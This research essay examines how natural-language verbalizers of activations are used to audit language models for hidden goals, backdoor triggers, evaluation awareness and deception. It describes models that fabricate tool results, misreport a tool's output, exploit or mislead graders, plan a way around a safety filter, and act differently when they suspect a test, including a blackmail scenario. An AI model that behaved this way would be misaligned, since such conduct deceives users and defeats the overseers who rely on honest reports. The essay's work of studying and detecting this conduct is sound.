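In all of these tests, the investigator succeeds by naming something the researchers planted. None scores the investigator on predicting what the model will do with a new prompt.

Knowing a model's goal can be of little use for predicting its behavior, because the behavior also depends on the model's beliefs about how to achieve that goal. For example, knowing that a model exploits reward-model biases doesn't let us predict that it will put chocolate in an omelette unless we also know it has learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. This may be why agents with an NLA found the root cause of the reward-bias model's behavior without finding significantly more of its habits. The NLAs for the later layer mentioned specific biases but not the goal, so an auditor might learn more by using both layers.

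A list of habits doesn't establish a goal either. A model with 47 separate habits and a model with one goal that produces all 47 could behave identically on every prompt like those in training. They would differ on other prompts, so an audit could continue after the investigator has named a goal:

1. The investigator writes down the goal, the beliefs that go with it, and a rival explanation of the same evidence.
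2. For each explanation, the investigator states how likely a specific behavior is on prompts that nobody has tried, choosing prompts where the explanations disagree.
3. Another investigator, with the same time and tools but no verbalizations, also makes predictions.
4. The researchers run the prompts on the model organism and on the original model, then score all the predictions.

The five preferences that the reward-bias model's training documents described, but that it was never trained to act on, would suit this well. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) quotes one of them, which is that reward models supposedly give higher ratings to Spanish replies that contain a color word.

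As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an investigator has seen chocolate in several recipes and is considering two explanations. One is that the model writes whatever it believes reward models prefer. The other is that it has picked up some odd habits, including chocolate. The investigator collects 100 everyday questions in Spanish that don't call for a color, such as how to renew a library card. The original model uses a color word in 10% of its replies. If the goal explanation is right, the investigator expects the organism to use one in 70%. If the model has only habits, the rate should stay at 10%. The table gives the Brier score, for which lower is better, in two possible outcomes:

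| Organism's replies with a color word | Goal explanation | Habit explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 12 of 100 | 0.44 | 0.11 |

The same questions in English are a useful control, because neither explanation predicts extra color words there.

The second outcome wouldn't rule out the goal, since the model might have forgotten what it read about Spanish. The investigator also might not know about that preference. A further test avoids both problems by adding a new belief. The prompt could include a short news item saying that reward models favor replies that mention a river, followed by an unrelated question. A model with the goal should then mention rivers more often than the original model does given the same prompt. The test needs this comparison because any model may repeat a word from its prompt.

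Verbalizations that name a model's goals may not help predict what it does next. The CHIVE simulators had to predict behavior on changed prompts, and neither oracles nor NLAs helped them.

### Whether model organisms are too easy

A method that finds the hidden goal in every model organism might still fail on models that acquire a goal by accident. Minder and colleagues argue that narrow fine-tuning, meaning further training on a single topic, leaves unusually readable traces. They studied 33 organisms, including models with false beliefs about baking, models with secret words and a model trained to love cats. The average difference in activations between the original and fine-tuned models, over the first few tokens of random web text, revealed what most of the organisms had learned. An agent that received this information and could send five prompts identified the general topic for 91% of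 the organisms, compared with 39% when it could send 50 prompts but had no activation information. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left few or no such traces.

They attribute this to the fine-tuning examples sharing a topic, which lets a model lower its error by representing that topic all the time. When they removed this constant signal from three models, all three became worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. A verbalizer that names a planted secret may be detecting such a signal, which a goal acquired during varied training might not produce.

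Researchers can weaken the traces by mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Minder and colleagues found that this removed most of them, although some models then learned the planted facts less well. When the data contained equal amounts of the original and unrelated text, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. Karvonen and colleagues had diluted the training of their secret-word and gender models in this way, and the oracles still found the secrets, so their success is harder to attribute to narrow training.

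Dilution may not remove every trace of fine-tuning, however. Kocher and colleagues compare the next-token scores of the fine-tuned and original models on ordinary text and list the tokens that fine-tuning raised most often. This method worked better than the activation difference lens at every level of dilution they tried, including when there was twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning text. They also applied it to an open version of the reward-bias model, based on Llama 3.3 70B. The list included words related to at least a third of the 52 biases, such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language), and several forms of "AI" were near the top. If the Haiku version has similar traces, they may have made the NLA's task easier. The method uses no activations, so it is an easy baseline to run for any verbalizer that reads activation differences.

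The *AuditBench* results are a more direct reason for doubt. Tools that helped with one kind of organism made results worse with another, even when both had the same hidden behavior, so success on a single organism is weak evidence about models in general. Failure is more informative, because a verbalizer that can't find a goal with unusually strong traces is unlikely to find one with weaker traces.

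### Triggers that a verbalizer may miss

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model can't describe its trigger, even when other techniques can detect it. If so, a verbalizer that began as a copy of the model might have the same limitation. They call this speculative and report that it doesn't seem to have hindered their audits. But the audits they describe didn't involve a planted trigger, so they provide little evidence about this limitation.

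A trigger could also be missing from the activation. The model may represent a trigger phrase only when someone uses it, since the phrase doesn't matter at any other time, whereas a secret word is relevant whenever its model plays the game and so may be present in many activations. If the activation doesn't contain the trigger, a better verbalizer would not help.

One organism in *AuditBench* comes close to having a backdoor. It gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. None of the tools that use activations helped the agent discover this. The oracle and the sparse autoencoder used activations from 50 general prompts, which may never have brought up the condition. The agent succeeded by having the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared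 how the model treated people from different companies. On the two versions with weaker concealment training, the agent found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs and 14 of 16 runs. The model could therefore express the condition in words, but the agent had to get it from the model's output rather than its activations.

A verbalizer that doesn't name the trigger in advance could still be useful if it gave a warning once the trigger appeared. Researchers could test this with a planted backdoor and pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they contain the trigger. They would verbalize activations from after the point where the prompts differ and remove the trigger phrase from the verbalizations. A simulator would then read the verbalizations and predict which prompt will set off the hidden behavior. As with the earlier controls, a probe trained on the same activations would help explain a failure.

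## Detecting unspoken awareness and deception without a known answer

An ordinary model, unlike a model organism, has no planted goal to check a verbalization against. If a verbalization describes the model as suspecting a test or intending to mislead the user, researchers have no known belief or intention to compare it with.

Denamganaï separates three kinds of truth about a model. The first kind is about the conversation, such as "the user is asking about trains", and anyone can check it by reading the conversation. The second is about the activation. The third is about the whole computation, including what the model plans or intends, and most safety questions are of this kind. His own experiment, in which true accounts did only slightly better than altered ones, covered only the first kind.

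Claims about beliefs and intentions need to be tested indirectly, through the consequences a belief should have. If a model suspects it is being tested, signs of suspicion should become more common as the conversation looks more like a test, and the suspicion may also change what the model does.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The test is whether Claude will blackmail him. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 chose not to, and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA's text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

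To turn such observations into a measurement, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues verbalized the activations at 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript, excluding tool calls. They used a grader model to classify whether each verbalization referred to a test, and counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one did. They used a separate grader to check whether the model had voiced any suspicion in its own text.

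The difficulty was separating references to a test from descriptions of a task's format or subject. "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" counted as a reference to a test because GPQA is a well-known set of science questions for testing models, while "Indian chemistry exam format" counted only as a description. Two of the researchers graded 186 verbalizations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. The grader's judgments therefore largely match people's, but this doesn't show that the verbalizations are right about the model.

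To find out whether the measure follows the model's belief, the researchers changed the conditions in three ways:

| Change | Expected effect on measured awareness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations instead of real use | Higher | Above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, against 4% for real coding sessions |
| Steering toward or away from evaluation awareness | Higher or lower | As expected on all six evaluations |
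| More realistic prompts | Lower | Equal or lower on all 11 evaluations, with several differences within the noise |

On 7 of the 10 evaluations where the measure was above 5%, the model never voiced suspicion. Anthropic gives figures for two of the evaluations: 16% on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, where it also voiced no suspicion, and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems. The measure was below 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

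The 4% for real coding sessions comes from 2 of 50 transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could be from about 1% to 14%, so an evaluation that scores 6% is hard to distinguish from this control, but one that scores 26% is clearly higher.

For the steering test, the researchers calculated the difference in activations between a prompt stating that the model is being tested and a matched prompt without that statement. They then added this difference to the model's activations at every layer, or subtracted it from them. The measure changed as expected even on general-knowledge and science questions where the model never mentioned a test. For the realism test, Claude rewrote the user's prompts, turning one multiple-choice chemistry problem into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying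 it.

#### The blackmail result

The blackmail test was the only evaluation where the model said it suspected a test in more than 5% of transcripts, and the only one where the NLA measure was lower than spoken awareness. Sampling explains part of this, because the replies run to thousands of tokens and 50 random tokens can easily miss the few sentences where the model mentions a test. But verbalizations of tokens right next to those sentences didn't mention a test either.

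This miss is serious because an explicit statement of suspicion is the closest thing the study has to a known answer. A low score on any of the other evaluations is therefore weak evidence that the model suspected nothing.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the measure is not calibrated. A score of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time, and they call the rule that one token in 50 is enough arbitrary. A short calculation shows how much the rule matters. If the grader wrongly flags a share p of verbalizations, and the errors are independent, the share of transcripts it wrongly flags is

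1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

If p is only 0.1%, this is 4.9% with 50 sampled tokens. Sampling 200 tokens would raise it to 18% without any change in the model. The researchers therefore recommend using the measure to compare evaluations or conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes something.

#### Whose recognition the text reports

Text inversion could produce much of this pattern. A verbalizer that recovered the gist of a prompt could recognize a benchmark question itself, whether or not the target model had, and would do so less often with the realistic versions. Steering rules out this explanation because it changes the activation directly. But the added vector came from a prompt about testing, so a verbalizer that reads out injected concepts would mention testing anyway.

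A transcript-only baseline would help to check this. If an ordinary Claude's judgments of the same transcripts varied in the same way, comparing evaluations with real use, and original prompts with realistic ones, would provide little evidence about what Opus 4.6 had recognized.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also discuss asking the target model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation, but they prefer the NLA for two reasons. First, a model reviewing the whole conversation may put together clues it had missed at the time, while a verbalizer receives only one activation and has less to infer from. Second, a deceptive model might lie, while a verbalizer's training rewards it for conveying what the activation contains. Both arguments are plausible, though the researchers present the first as speculation. Bersia and Gaintseva's results with secret words suggest that the second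 is weaker if the verbalizer started as a copy of the deceptive model.

The realism edits could also serve as cases for a prediction test like CHIVE's. If unspoken awareness affects how the model acts, the NLA's text should help a simulator predict which edits change the model's behavior, such as whether it deletes a user's files. The published study measures how often the text mentions a test, but not whether those mentions predict the model's behavior.

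### Invented results after a tool fails

Deception is easier to test when researchers know that a statement is false. Bazzani and Mossing wrote 62 office tasks that ask a model to look up an identifier, find a citation or check a status. Every task is impossible because a tool the model needs is broken. An honest assistant would report the failure. The researchers kept the cases where Qwen3-8B, over 24 attempts, reliably made up the missing value without saying so.

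They then averaged the activations around the end of the invented value and generated 48 verbalizations of the average. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each one from 0 to 10 for whether it indicated that the information was made up. Typical indications were phrases such as "mock license records" and "fake wallet audit results". A score of 7 or more counted as a detection, and about 1% of verbalizations reached that score in transcripts with no fabrication.

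Unlike with secret words, averaging over more tokens helped, up to the length of the invented passage. Verbalizations from anywhere in an invented passage were about equally likely to mention the invention, so averaging kept that signal and canceled out details specific to each token. An auditor could therefore use fewer verbalizations to check long transcripts for fabrication.

However, the results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing don't use this test to compare verbalizers. Two NLAs that differ only in their random seed may differ greatly in how often they reveal a fabrication.

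A false-positive rate of 1% is low for an experiment but high for monitoring. Suppose one reply in 1,000 contains a fabrication, and a monitor that checks one verbalization per reply catches half of the fabrications. In 100,000 replies, it would correctly flag 50 and wrongly flag 999, so fewer than 5% of its warnings would be correct.

The word "mock" also has two possible sources. The activation may encode that the model made the value up, or the value may just look like sample data, as a license number ending in 12345 would. To separate these, researchers could have a working tool return the exact value the model had invented, so that the model's reply would be word for word the same, but true. If "mock" still appeared in the verbalizations, the word would be coming from how the value looks.

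### The misreported tool result

In the arithmetic case described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 although the code tool had returned 492, and the NLA's text mentioned deception only at the answer token. The circumstances looked suspicious because the system prompt instructed the model to report results accurately and described tool outputs as hidden from the user, who therefore could not have noticed the conflict.

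Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced the answer with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was reading the problem, before it called the tool. A feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's result. The model's answer drew on both, but more strongly on the number it had already worked out.

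The graph shows where 491 came from but not why the model didn't mention the conflict, an omission that could mislead a user. The lack of deception-related text before the answer fits the researchers' view that the model hadn't planned to deceive. But this absence is only weak evidence, because the blackmail test showed that an NLA can miss a suspicion the model states outright a few tokens away.

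Changing the set-up would test both parts of the explanation. If the model relies on an answer it has already worked out, it should report the tool's result when the arithmetic is too hard to do without the tool. If it stays quiet because the user can't see the tool's output, it should mention the conflict once the system prompt states that the user can see everything. A model that simply trusts its own arithmetic should not change its behavior in the second case.

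### NLA evidence in two system cards

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, at the time its most capable model, Anthropic applied a verbalizer to simulated conversations from its automated audits, after removing those that openly mentioned testing. It used the token just before each reply. The results were:

- 83.0% of the model's turns showed no evaluation awareness.
- 9.4% were ambiguous.
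- 7.6% showed awareness, and in most of these the model didn't voice it.

In real coding sessions, only 7 of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) showed unspoken awareness. Anthropic notes that the false-positive rate could be higher in real conversations with higher stakes. The audits involved dramatic situations such as shutdowns and discoveries of wrongdoing, while the coding sessions were mostly routine, which may partly explain the gap between 7.6% and 0.3%. Real conversations about equally serious matters would be a fairer control.

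Anthropic also built a probe for evaluation awareness from pairs of prompts, and its results correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's. If both tools measured the same belief well, their results should correlate more strongly. The card describes four conversations that both tools flagged, including one where a user tried to buy enriched uranium. Agreement makes these cases more convincing, but we can't judge either tool's reliability from examples chosen because the two agree.

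The verbalizations also suggested that the model sometimes thought about a grader, the program or model that scores its work during training. In one training episode, the model broke a rule of its task, and the verbalizations described an attempt to mislead a grader that the model never mentioned in its output. In another, verbalizations of about 10% of the tokens referred to a grader, but Anthropic found no sparse autoencoder feature for grading. The company trusts the verbalizer here because these references recurred so often, and suspects that the autoencoder was too limited. Anthropic did not test whether thoughts about a grader changed the model's behavior in either episode.

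In a third case, two tools suggested different motives. A safety filter blocked something the model was trying to do, and the model planned a way around the filter. Features related to secrecy and policy violations became active, but the verbalizations described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic's explanation is that the features reflected the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. Someone using only one of the tools could have reached a much more confident conclusion.

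Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a larger search. The researchers took tens of thousands of training episodes, verbalized the activations at 50 random tokens from each, and used a classifier to look for reasoning about a grader. In around 5% of episodes, they found such reasoning although neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In 0.5%, a second classifier judged that the model was trying to exploit the grader, but some of those prompts did mention grading.

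Anthropic calls these results preliminary and doesn't trust the exact rates. They may be too low because most tokens went unchecked, or too high because of false positives. If one verbalization in 50 was enough to flag an episode, an error rate of 0.1% per verbalization would falsely flag about 5% of episodes. The card gives no false-positive rate for this search. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that rates of both kinds of awareness were also significant in Claude Mythos 5, and that the model didn't always voice this awareness.

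### Four claims about deception

A verbalization that mentions deception may support any of four claims, each of which needs different evidence. Suppose that in the airport example, the system prompt contains a timetable with a train at 5:10 and a note that the operator earns a commission on taxi bookings. The model tells the user that no train runs early enough and recommends a taxi. The NLA's text at that point includes "misleading the user about trains".

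| Claim | Prediction that would test it |
|---|---|
| The model represents deception as a topic | Similar text appears when the model honestly summarizes an article about taxi scams, but not an article about taxi fares |
| The model knows that its statement is false | With the same timetable and no commission, the model names the 5:10 train |
| The model intends to mislead | The false statement disappears once the user has seen the timetable, and the model invents problems with taxis if the commission is on train tickets |
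| The model will mislead again | The model makes false statements at the predicted rate in new settings, such as hotel bookings |

#### Deception as a topic

Evidence for this claim is the easiest to find and the least alarming. When Anthropic searched training transcripts for features related to deception, it had to remove groups of transcripts where the model was only reading about deception or writing fiction. A representation of wrongdoing can also prevent the wrongdoing. In one transcript, Mythos Preview was searching for credentials it didn't have. When researchers strengthened a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model often stopped and refused to continue. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model no longer thought of that approach. A simulator that predicted misconduct whenever a verbalization mentioned risk would often be wrong.

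#### Knowing that a statement is false

Naming the 5:10 train in another conversation shows that the model can read the timetable, but it may still have overlooked the train when it wrote the false reply. Evidence from the reply itself is therefore important. The Opus 4.8 card has two examples, which came from sparse autoencoders and related tools, not NLAs. In one, a user asked the model to describe an image that wasn't there, and the model made up a description while a feature for missing attachments was active. In the other, the model dropped a correct claim after the user objected, and a feature labelled "not legitimate" became active. Anthropic describes such cases as knowing but not necessarily strategic dishonesty. The replies might have been aimed at pleasing the user, or might just have continued in the way that the request invited.

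#### Intending to mislead

A model intends to mislead only if it makes the false statement because of the effect on the user. Whether it makes the statement should then depend on what the user already knows. But a user who mentions having seen the timetable also draws the model's attention to it, which could correct an honest mistake. As a control, the system prompt could repeat the timetable, so that the model notices it but the user still doesn't know about the train. A model that made an honest mistake should correct itself in both cases, while one that intends to mislead should do so only when the user knows.

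Denamganaï argues for comparing contrary explanations in this way instead of scoring a single response as deceptive or not. Here, these would include an honest mistake and obedience to the operator. No one has shown that NLA text can be used to tell such explanations apart.

#### Misleading again

The third and last claims can each be true without the other. A model that habitually exaggerates may mislead users for years without intending to, and a model that lied once may have done so only because of an unusual prompt. A verbalization is valuable here to the extent that it improves predictions about new conversations. NLA text did not improve predictions on the related task in CHIVE.

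### Motives that predict the same behavior

Suppose that two explanations fit the taxi reply. The model may be trying to earn the commission by misleading users, or it may have learned from advertisements to exaggerate the benefits of any company that its prompt names. Let D be the deceptive motive and H the advertising habit. Evidence changes the odds between them according to Bayes' rule:

new odds of D to H = old odds × P(behavior | D) / P(behavior | H)

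If every test prompt names a company that pays a commission, both explanations might predict a false statement in 80% of replies. The likelihood ratio is then 1 for every reply, so even a thousand correct predictions would not change the odds between the explanations. A simulator given the verbalization "misleading the user for commission" could have perfect calibration and a large uplift even if that motive was wrong.

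A prompt that names a company but offers no commission separates the two explanations. If D, the deceptive motive, predicts a false statement in 10% of such replies and H, the habit, still predicts 80%, each false statement multiplies the odds of H over D by eight. But other motives may predict the same behavior as the favored explanation on every prompt tried so far. For example, a wish to please the operator could also lead the model to promote a company that pays no commission.

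Evaluation awareness makes this harder. A deceptive model that recognizes tests may be honest in all of them, just like a model with no deceptive motive. Telling the two apart requires prompts that the model treats as real use, and it may not treat a test prompt that way.

Anthropic has tried to get around this by suppressing the model's representations of evaluation awareness during its audits. The suppression moderately increased misbehavior in Mythos Preview, mostly cooperation with misuse. Deception increased only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. In Opus 4.8, unprompted deception and important omissions increased more noticeably. The model's reasoning often included a concern that its reply did not address.

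These increases are hard to interpret. In Opus 4.8, control vectors with no relevant meaning, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, also increased misbehavior, though by less. Steering made the model's output worse in general. A steered model may mislead users more often because that is how it would behave outside a test, or just because steering makes it less able to act on its own concerns.
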